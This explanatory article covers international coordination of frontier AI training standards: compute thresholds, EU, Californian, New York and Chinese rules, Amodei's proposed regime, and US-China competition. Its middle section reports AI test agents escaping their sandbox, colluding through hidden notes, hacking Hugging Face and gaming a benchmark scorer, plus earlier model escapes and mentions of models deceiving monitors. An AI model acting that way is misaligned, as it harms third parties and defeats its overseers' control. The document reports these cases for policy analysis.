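# International coordination of frontier AI training standards

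## Training standards and the national rules that exist

International coordination of frontier AI training standards is the attempt to align different states' rules for building the most capable AI models. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability reached so far. A training standard is a requirement on how a developer trains, tests or secures a model during development, not on how anyone sells or uses it afterwards. Companies in several countries can train frontier models, and the effects cross borders. A hacker in Brazil, for example, can use a model built in California to attack a hospital in Spain. Some researchers, executives and officials therefore conclude that states need common standards. Others think competition between states, above all between the United States and China, makes this impossible. Judging between these views requires knowing which national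 rules exist to coordinate. Fewer of them cover training itself than the amount of AI legislation would suggest.

### What a rule on training can attach to

Training starts with a network whose parameters, the numbers that turn an input into an output, are random. In pretraining, usually the longest stage, the developer feeds the network text, code and images, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters after each batch so that the network predicts the data better. In post-training, which follows, the developer trains the model on examples of good answers, or has it attempt tasks and adjusts the parameters to favour whatever scored well, a method called reinforcement learning. The finished parameters, also known as weights, are stored in files. Theft is a major concern because anyone with those files and enough chips can run the model. The company's staff may use the model for weeks to write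 code or run experiments before any customer can use it.

Legislators can most easily regulate training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. The rule can impose other duties or forbid training runs above the threshold. Legislators can also require a risk assessment before a run starts and at set points during it, or require the company to protect the model's weights from theft, including theft by employees. They can give outsiders a right to test the model while the company is still building it. They can also regulate the pace of development, for instance by making a company wait before it uses a new model to help design the next one.

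Most AI law does not regulate training. It governs what a company may sell, what it must label, or what a bank or hospital may do with a product. Unlike a rule on release or use, a training standard would bind a company even if it never let outsiders use its model. This difference matters in practice because models have already caused trouble before reaching customers. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four cases in which models from the American developer Anthropic got onto the internet from evaluation environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI disclosed similar testing incidents.

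### Counting training compute

A developer can work out the compute of a run from its hardware. It multiplies the number of chips by the peak speed of each chip in FLOP per second, by the share of that peak which the chips achieve in practice (the utilisation; chips spend much of their time waiting for data from one another), and by the length of the run in seconds. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, manages about 10^15 FLOP per second at the 16-bit precision often used in training. For 100,000 such chips at 40% utilisation over 90 days, the sum is:

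100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (90 × 86,400) ≈ 3 × 10^26 FLOP

The European Union sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP and California at 10^26. This cluster would pass the EU threshold on day 3 of the run and California's on day 29. About 3,200 of these chips would reach 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, and about 32,000 would reach 10^26.

Someone without the hardware logs can estimate training compute from the model's size and the amount of data used to train it. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the data: two to compute the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, released in December 2024, used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Multiplying those two numbers together and then by six gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. This is a third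 of the European threshold, yet V3 rivalled leading American models of its day on many tests.

Compute is a proxy for capability, and V3 shows one way it fails. Legislators still have decent reasons to use it. Capability has tended to rise with compute, and a company knows how much compute it plans to use before training starts, when there is no model yet to test for dangerous abilities. A high threshold also exempts universities and small firms. But better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed for a given ability. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, passes on some of the larger model's abilities using a small fraction of its compute. Models also gain ability by working longer on each answer, which uses compute after training that the threshold doesn't count. And as chips get cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more and more models that nobody would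 call frontier.

California's legislators seem to have anticipated much of this. Their definition, in the text reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together with the original run, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages. The legislators concede in the law's opening findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. The state's Department of Technology must also review the definitions every year from January 2027. It must consider, among other things, whether a company can tell before training that the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can check.

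### The regimes in December 2026

The European Union has the broadest binding rules. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. It must evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to provoke harmful behaviour, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the machines that hold it. These duties have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The duties cover any company that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. They also affect training, since notification can fall due in the middle of a run and developers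 must assess risks that stem from development. But the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so a company that never released its model would probably avoid most of the Act's requirements.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies more directly to training. A company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts training a model on which it intends to use more than 10^26 operations. Most duties fall on developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. These developers must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they assess catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable risk of contributing, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The framework must also cover the security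 of unreleased weights, the use of outside assessors, and the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, these developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use.

The developer must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The law also protects employees who work on such risks if they report them.

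These duties do cover models that are never released, but they set no safety standard. Each company chooses its own risk thresholds and remedies, and the law holds it to what it published. No official can stop a training run. The largest penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in the "large" class. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for it.

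New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so as of December 2026 it does not yet bind anyone. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed the final amendments on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendments brought it close to California's SB 53. The original bill combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a test of $100 million in computing costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, and the final version uses California's definition of the models it covers. As in California, penalties are capped at $1 million per violation, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The two laws differ in their regulators. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency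 and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes broad rulemaking powers for New York's Department of Financial Services, which might let the state tighten the details without a new statute.

Both state laws face some threat from the federal government. On 11 December 2025, President Donald Trump signed an order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it or it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal government body.

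The federal government has no binding rule on training. President Biden's order of October 2023 required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations, but Trump revoked it on his first day in office in January 2025. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees a more careful attitude in two directives of June 2026, an executive order on AI security and a national security memorandum. According to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), the order encourages developers to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release, down from 90 days in earlier drafts. The summary in AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026) also lists classified benchmarks for AI models. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank,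 disputes that this is voluntary in practice, arguing that Trump has in effect set up a licensing regime without authority from Congress and in near-total secrecy. Even if that is right, the licence applies only to releasing a model, and companies can still train one without permission.

China's main binding instrument is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. They cover companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China and exempt developers that do not. Providers whose services could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities before launch. The Measures also require training data to come from lawful sources and respect intellectual property and personal information. Under a supporting 2024 technical standard, developers sample each data source and exclude any with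 more than 5% illegal or harmful content. These rules constrain training by controlling what a model learns to say. The Measures contain no compute threshold and no duty to assess whether a model could escape control. A 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law commits the state in general terms to monitoring AI risks but places no specific duty on training runs.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026, is the odd one out, since it deals with training directly and binds nobody in law. The signatories are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia, all of them American. "Super intelligence" here just means AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, point out; it is the president's preferred name for the technology. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should, under the Accord, set up four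 layers of control, which Mascellino describes:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training as well as deployment, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that keep models from breaking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they bring to light
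- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the same controls
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and sees that repairs happen

On paper this goes further into the training process than SB 53, which leaves each company to describe its own approach to outside assessment. But the Accord sets no threshold, deadline or penalty. Trump called it "morally binding", and *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) found no announced means of enforcement. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) treats it as self-regulation made official, with a vague reference to possible future laws. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and those meetings could matter more than the text.

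### Amodei's outline of a fuller regime

As of December 2026, the binding rules are mostly about disclosure, and no government described here has taken the power to stop a training run because the model looks too dangerous. The best recent source on what a fuller regime would contain is *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive. It offers what he calls an early outline of US legislation, built on five principles. It follows a three-step plan he published in September, which also covered coordination with China.

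His first proposal, on risk assessment, would require a company to assess alignment, monitoring and security each time it starts training a new frontier model or using one internally, and to disclose serious incidents publicly. California's law requires the detailed public reporting when a company deploys a model, so his proposal would move the work earlier, to the start of the training run.

Under the next principle, government agencies, or third parties that they license, would have to test frontier models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and other national security risks. The strongest power in the outline would let the government block commercial releases as well as internal training or deployment, subject to a defined administrative process that guards against what Amodei calls "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls" (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules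 as Democrats eye oversight*). To check on companies between tests, every frontier developer would have to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with roughly employee-like access. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, compares them to the examiners whom bank supervisors keep on site.

The remaining two principles are about pace. One is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable successors. Amodei treats this as a spectrum. At one end, companies have for years used models to filter data and speed up calculations. At the other, a model would build its successor without human involvement or understanding, which he thinks may soon be possible and would be dangerous. He proposes a waiting period, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable frontier model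 to improve future ones. A qualified agency could extend this period substantially.

The last principle would hold back capability across the whole industry. The law could either cap the compute companies spend on capabilities research or block models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security. Parekh writes that Amodei now prefers the thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer, while a cap only slows it down. Parekh adds that the thresholds, combined with the power to block training, amount to something close to a licence to train.

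Informed critics object most strongly over the choice between caps and thresholds. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supports the assessments, the testing and the embedded evaluators, and agrees that government should be able to block training, but he prefers caps on research compute. Part of the difficulty is that a capability threshold needs a test that people trust, and Lifland expects contested judgement calls given the present science of risk assessment. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on federal proposals from before Amodei's essay, similarly argues that the evaluation methods, the metrics for recursive self-improvement and loss of control, and the certified assessors that such laws rely on do not yet exist and will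 take years to develop. Compute is a flawed proxy, but an inspector can at least count chips and hours, which is a serious advantage for a regime that would have to start soon.

Lifland's group also estimated that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. This assumes that the waiting period began in January 2027 and applied to every incremental improvement, which Lifland calls a generous assumption. The medians come from very wide distributions in the group's own model, so they give only a rough sense of scale. By this estimate, the most novel item in the outline would delay these milestones by months, while Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown.

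Amodei wants any federal law to be mainly a floor, with states free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as also insisting that compliance should not shield a company from liability for the harm it causes. According to Parekh, Amodei intends the principles for state and non-US laws as well, so other countries could adopt the outline.

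Anthropic has begun to follow parts of it voluntarily. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) lists the steps, which Amodei presents as experiments, not permanent commitments. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on making later models more capable, though safety and security work can continue. It has delayed pretraining its next model from November to at least January to improve weight security and alignment. It is moving more than 100 additional technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, and it has paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve.

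The wait is a small fraction of what Amodei would put into law. Lifland estimates that keeping to it throughout the period of rapid automation would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively, and that the six-week training delay, during which other research continues, puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Amodei acknowledges that steps like these cannot replace a law. In a passage that Stanton quotes, he writes that even if most companies behave safely, a single one that doesn't can endanger the public.

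### Whether Congress has such a bill

Congress does not appear to have a bill of this kind before it. Stanton describes federal AI legislation as largely stalled. According to Mowshowitz, the three bills Amodei backs by name (MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security) concern exports of chips and chip-making equipment. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a narrower bill in September 2025 that would require developers to put advanced systems through a federal testing programme before release. By June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had put out a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, for comment. The White House's own proposal would pre-empt state AI laws and create no new regulatory bodies, according to the summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026).

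The position may change in January 2027, when the Democrats take control of both houses. A spokesperson for Chuck Schumer, their leader in the Senate, has promised comprehensive AI legislation. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, told Stanton that some Republicans may be willing to cooperate on safety. Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects the administration to veto whatever passes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, which would require many Republican votes.

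## Why one country's training rules may not be enough

Even if Congress passed every item in Amodei's outline, the law would mostly bind American companies. The case for extending such a regime abroad rests on four premises:

1. Harm from a model does not stay in the country where the developer trained it.
2. Training can move abroad, or foreign rivals can do it instead.
3. Those rivals are close enough behind to matter.
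4. Restraint costs the companies and countries that practise it.

The case for international coordination depends on foreign rivals being close behind the United States and on restraint putting a country at a disadvantage. If rivals were ten years behind, the United States could set its own training rules without hurrying. Countries would also have little reason to wait for one another if restraint had no drawbacks.

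### Harm beyond the developer

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents running a research model that the company never meant to release caused most of the damage. OpenAI was measuring their hacking skills on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer called a flag. The benchmark includes 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had solved, some of which may have no solution.

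OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they could reach an internal service for downloading software packages. They left each other notes in its files and directory names, and made it send requests to the internet on their behalf. On 9 July one agent took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform. The next day another agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials exposed online. Using these and some previously unknown software flaws, the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took a limited amount of private data and collected passwords and keys for its production systems.

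Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. Their report is Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. According to Forlini (2026), *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, the investigators counted 1,200 agents that exchanged 70,000 messages, and 700 of those agents joined the attack. The agents could already produce the flags by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could make the cheating look legitimate. The attack didn't help them, because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how an agent had obtained its flag.

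Forlini reports that Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July and that OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the intruders had touched OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that the intruders were its own agents.

A law that covers only products would have missed this case, as it would have missed the Anthropic cases. This case is a weaker example of harm across borders, since Hugging Face is also based in the United States. But the agents' methods did not depend on where the victim was. If they had targeted a hospital in Lyon, French rules on training would not have bound a developer in San Francisco.

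The damage was small this time, but Amodei (2026), an AI executive, worries in *We Must Pace the Frontier* about a more capable swarm that is just as badly aligned. In his judgement, within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over much of the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Opponents of international rules can also use the incident to support their case. OpenAI is an American company, so an American rule on isolating and monitoring test agents would have covered the incident without a treaty. As long as nearly all frontier developers are in one or two countries, those countries can prevent most such harm with domestic rules. This argument seems right for now, but it holds only while few others have models this capable, and OpenAI warns that many outside models, including open-source ones, will "soon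 reach comparable capabilities".

### Where training could go

Leakage is the shift of a regulated activity to places or actors that the rule does not cover. Economists use the word when factories move abroad to escape a carbon price, and when foreign factories expand because domestic ones now pay it. AI training could leak in both ways, since a company could move its training runs to another country, or it could stay, slow down, and lose ground to foreign developers that the rule does not cover.

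Moving a training run abroad is technically easy, since a company can rent chips there while its staff stay at home, but finding enough chips is hard. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI computing power shipped since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. That leaves less than a fifth for the rest of the world. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

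China's share of the world's AI chips depends on what one counts. Based on purchases, Epoch AI found that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, and that this share had fallen over time. Epoch AI's older count of large chip clusters, from May 2025, put China's share at 15% and the United States' at about three-quarters. Chinese developers can also rent chips abroad, so the location of chips is a poor guide to who trains on them. Epoch AI notes that American export rules generally let Chinese developers use cloud computing outside China, subject to limits on end use and checks against sanctions lists.

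American developers therefore seem unlikely to leave in large numbers. There seems to be no well-documented case of a company moving a frontier training run abroad to avoid a safety rule, though the rules so far have been light enough to give companies little reason to move.

Losing ground to foreign rivals is the more serious form of leakage, because a rival needs only a small part of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China, making up roughly a third of the country's computing power. A 90-day training run at California's threshold takes about 32,000 H100s, so the smuggled chips alone could in principle support 20 such runs at once, if their owners gathered them in large clusters and used them for nothing else.

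The United States and China now account for nearly all frontier training compute, according to Dror Poleg's country-by-country chart of the models in Epoch's database. So for the next few years, any frontier training that American rules displace will mostly move to China.

### How far behind the rivals are

Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, as measured by its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14, in data that run to about the start of 2026. Kyle Chan testified to a congressional committee in April 2026 that the lag was several months or more. The most recent figure is from November 2026, when Amodei wrote that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym,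 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index report instead describes the gap as "effectively closed", with models from the two countries trading the lead several times since early 2025 and the best American model only 2.7% ahead in March 2026, according to Business Today (2026). Part of the disagreement must come from the choice of tests, since the two groups don't agree on whether China has ever led.

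In April 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which scores about 152 on Epoch's index. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scores about 159. The scores differ by only 5%, and their margins of error overlap, but a gap of this size corresponds to about four months of progress. Months are a more useful unit than percentages for someone designing a rule, because complying with the rule takes time.

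Kimi K2.6 is also an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters and run it. Epoch AI estimates, from data up to about May, that the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. This may be the more worrying number, because once a model's weights are public, users can train away its safeguards and nobody can recall it. If a closed American model gains a dangerous ability, a model with similar general capability could be available to everyone about four months later, even if the closed model's developer guards it perfectly. It is less certain that the open model would have the same dangerous ability, because the index measures general performance.

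Rivals can also catch up with far less compute than the leader used. Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in July 2025, scores 147 on the index, and Epoch AI puts its training compute at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a figure it labels speculative. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that Moonshot released in January 2026, scores 148 with an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about 86 times less. Like DeepSeek's V3, Kimi K2.5 falls below even the European threshold.

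There are reasons to expect the gap to grow. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 if it can't buy foreign memory. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together. American officials also use export controls to widen the gap. The real American lead may already be longer than it looks, because the published comparisons cover only released models, and the model behind the Hugging Face attack was never for sale. But Chinese developers have stayed within 14 months of American ones despite years of chip shortages.

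Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, questions whether a gap of this size matters at all. He accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how a marginal advantage in frontier models would turn into military domination, and why it should count for more than manufacturing, energy or alliances. This is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks a six-month lead is enough to win everything. It is weaker when the concern is safety, because a follower's model could attack a hospital or help someone make a pathogen once it is capable enough, even if it still trails the leader's.

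### What restraint costs

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development. They write that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Amodei writes that Anthropic has nonetheless given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead many times for the sake of its mission. President Trump seems to feel the pressure between countries. According to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), he has resisted stronger regulation on the ground that it could let China pull ahead, and has repeatedly declared that the nation that leads on AI "wins".

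There is little direct evidence on the size of these costs, and some of it suggests that restraint can help a company. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading when it announced that it would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh. This is weak evidence, because it covers only one morning and the company announced several other things that day. Amodei also describes a benefit of restraint. He says that when new recruits chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies soon become more interested in the practice.

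The AI Futures Project estimates that the six-week delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which helps explain why the delay might have so little downside. Lifland and his colleagues took this median estimate from their own model of AI takeoff, the period in which AI systems speed up AI research by doing more and more of it. They assumed that Anthropic stops only the pretraining run, and they think the true effect is slightly larger.

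Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. His judgement is compatible with the forecasters' because he is comparing the delay with the gap between Anthropic and its competitors, while they are estimating when dangerous AI will arrive.

A recurring wait has a larger effect, according to *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), which used the same takeoff model to study the waiting period that Amodei proposes. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. Gould and Bostock explain that the delays aren't longer because researchers keep working with the best AI already in use, which is only slightly worse than the one being held back. Because these results come from the same takeoff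 model as Lifland's, they don't independently confirm his.

So cheap restraint exists, but it buys days or months. The competitive pressure applies to restraint long enough to change the outcome.

### How much time a country can buy alone

A toy model makes the trade-off clearer. The following is an illustration with made-up speeds, not a forecast.

Measure capability in months of progress at normal speed. The leader starts 6 months ahead and slows to half speed, while the follower keeps to full speed. The gap shrinks by half a month every month, so the follower draws level after:

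6 / (1 − 0.5) = 12 months

If a country slows its AI development while an independent rival continues at full speed, it can delay the most capable model in the world by no more than its lead. Suppose the lead is 6 months and the country slows to half speed. The rival catches up after 12 months, when the leader has made 6 months of progress instead of 12, so the most capable model is 6 months behind where it would have been. The delay at that point is 6 months however much the leader slows. If the leader stops completely, the rival catches up after 6 months. If it slows by only a quarter, the rival needs 24 months.

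Copying changes this. A developer distils a rival's model by sending it a very large number of questions and training on the answers, so it mostly gains abilities that the rival's model already has. A follower who relies on this therefore has less to gain when the leader slows down. Suppose half of the follower's progress comes from copying the leader, by distillation, theft or any other route. When the leader falls to half speed, the follower falls to 0.75, and it draws level after:

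6 / (0.75 − 0.5) = 24 months

The frontier is then 12 months behind where it would have been. In general, the delay equals the lead divided by the share of progress that the follower makes on its own.

| Share of the follower's progress that comes from copying | Follower's speed when the leader halves its own | Months until the follower draws level | Delay to the frontier by then, in months |
|---|---|---|---|
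| None | 1 | 12 | 6 |
| Half | 0.75 | 24 | 12 |
| Three-quarters | 0.625 | 48 | 24 |

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, make the same argument in words. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil, and worse algorithms and models to steal. Distillation therefore keeps the follower close while the leader moves at full speed, but holds the follower back when the leader slows. If copying explains why the American lead is short, an American slowdown should achieve more than the size of the lead suggests.

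The most important number is the share of China's AI progress that comes from copying, and no good public measurement of it seems to exist. ABC News reports that the American government has accused China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American systems, and that China has accused the United States of trying to build a monopoly. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict access to their models in China. Outsiders can't tell from any of this whether copying accounts for a tenth of Chinese progress or most of it.

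The table probably makes the slowdown look somewhat better than it would be. A follower that has almost caught up has little left to copy and must rely on its own research, and it can keep distilling models that are already public for some time after the leader slows. Speeds also won't stay constant if AI takes over more of the research. The model also treats each country as a single developer, although the six-week delay shows how little happens if one company pauses one activity.

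Even so, the arithmetic clarifies a disagreement between Amodei and his critics. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Given the average US lead of seven months, a slowdown by the United States alone would delay that point by seven months if China's progress were independent, and by 14 if half of it came from copying. Fourteen months would just reach the low end of what he wants.

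Lifland wants a slowdown of many years. The American lead is nowhere near long enough for that, so he thinks international coordination is probably unavoidable. A five-year delay would require almost 90% of Chinese progress to come from copying, which is hard to believe. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. It would resume only if negotiations failed, and then as slowly as it could without losing. A country's need for foreign partners therefore depends on how long it takes to learn to build these systems safely, and informed people disagree about that by years.

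### Which rules need foreign counterparts

A single country's rules can work on their own if they make its developers more careful without slowing them much. A duty to isolate test agents and monitor them in real time would have addressed much of what went wrong at OpenAI, regardless of what China did. The same goes for incident reports and embedded evaluators. Security for model weights is even better suited to a single country because it protects the public from stolen models. It also makes copying harder, which lengthens the country's lead, as do measures against distillation.

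Short waits can also work without a matching Chinese rule, as long as they are shorter than the American lead. Under Amodei's wait of 60 to 90 days, American companies would still have better models to work with than a Chinese developer four months behind. Lifland and colleagues suggest a much stricter rule, under which companies could use only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. A Chinese developer seven months behind, with no such rule, could then do its research with a better model than an American company could use. The American company would still have far more chips, but at roughly this point a rule begins to need a Chinese counterpart.

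Long slowdowns in AI development require an international agreement. These include tight caps on research compute, and any power to block training until safety catches up, if regulators expect to use that power for more than a few months at a time. Because the United States and China do nearly all frontier training, an agreement between the two would cover most of the problem at first.

Rules meant to prevent anyone from gaining a particular ability depend most on other countries. If a government forbids its developers to build models that can help make a biological weapon, a single open-weight release in another country can undo the benefit. Such a rule may still give defenders several months to prepare, but it can't last unless every state with a capable developer adopts it too. The number of those states will grow as the compute needed for a given ability falls.

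Most countries have no frontier developer. A training standard in Spain or Brazil that applied only to domestic companies would bind almost nobody, so these countries depend on rules that apply to foreign companies. Their bargaining power comes from control over access to their customers.

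## Applying national law to foreign developers

The European Union can decide which AI models companies may sell to the about 450 million people in its 27 member states, even though a member such as Spain cannot send inspectors into a data centre in Texas. This is a form of extraterritorial reach, the application of one state's law to conduct or companies outside its territory. The EU relies on it more than any other jurisdiction to regulate frontier AI, and a dispute with two American developers may soon show how far EU law extends.

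### Grounds for reaching abroad

A national law on training can apply based on where the training happens, where the company is based, or where it sells its product. If the law covers training within the country, the state can inspect the building and, if necessary, cut off the power, but a developer can avoid the law by renting chips in another country. If it covers companies based in the country, it also applies to their training abroad. An American law of this kind would cover an American company's cluster in Norway, but not a Chinese competitor. A law based on sales covers only developers that want customers in the country, wherever they train.

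Some laws apply to foreign developers on other grounds. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. American export rules can still apply to American technology after foreigners acquire it.

A legislature can write rules for companies anywhere in the world, but its regulators can collect fines only from those with money, staff or customers in their jurisdiction.

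### The Brussels effect

In 2012 Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" for companies' practice of following EU rules worldwide, even where the EU doesn't require it. For example, the EU required new phones to have a USB-C charging port from the end of 2024, and Apple put one on iPhones everywhere. But when EU competition law required Apple to allow rival app stores on the iPhone in 2024, Apple allowed them only in the EU.

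Bradford's theory has five conditions, which help to explain the difference:

- The market is so large that companies won't give it up.
- The regulator has the expertise and the legal powers to enforce its rules.
- The rules are stricter than those elsewhere, so a company that meets them usually satisfies other countries too.
- The target of the rule can't move away. Consumers stay where they are, whereas a bank can shift its trading to another city.
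- Companies find it impractical or too expensive to make a separate version for one market.

Frontier training meets the last condition for the Brussels effect unusually well because pretraining costs so much that a developer normally trains one model and sells it everywhere. If the developer removes data about pathogens from the training set to satisfy European officials, customers in Brazil get the same safer model. Filters, labels and release dates are much easier to vary by country. The effect should therefore be stronger for training standards than for most rules on how people use AI, as long as the developer wants to sell in Europe.

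### How the AI Act covers foreign companies

The AI Act reaches foreign developers mainly through the models they supply to the Union market. Article 2, as reproduced in AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), covers providers that place general-purpose models on that market, wherever the providers are based. A provider is, roughly, a company that develops a model and puts it on the market under its own name. Placing a model on the market means making it available there for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. The location of the chips makes no difference. According to a table in Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024), a company from outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative inside it, so that the Commission has someone to deal with.

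The heaviest duties fall on developers of models above the Act's compute threshold, and several of them concern training. The duty to notify the Commission can arise before a training run begins. The developer must document how it trained the model, on what data and with how much compute, and publish a summary of the training content. The broadest duty, in Article 55 (reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*), is to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale or use.

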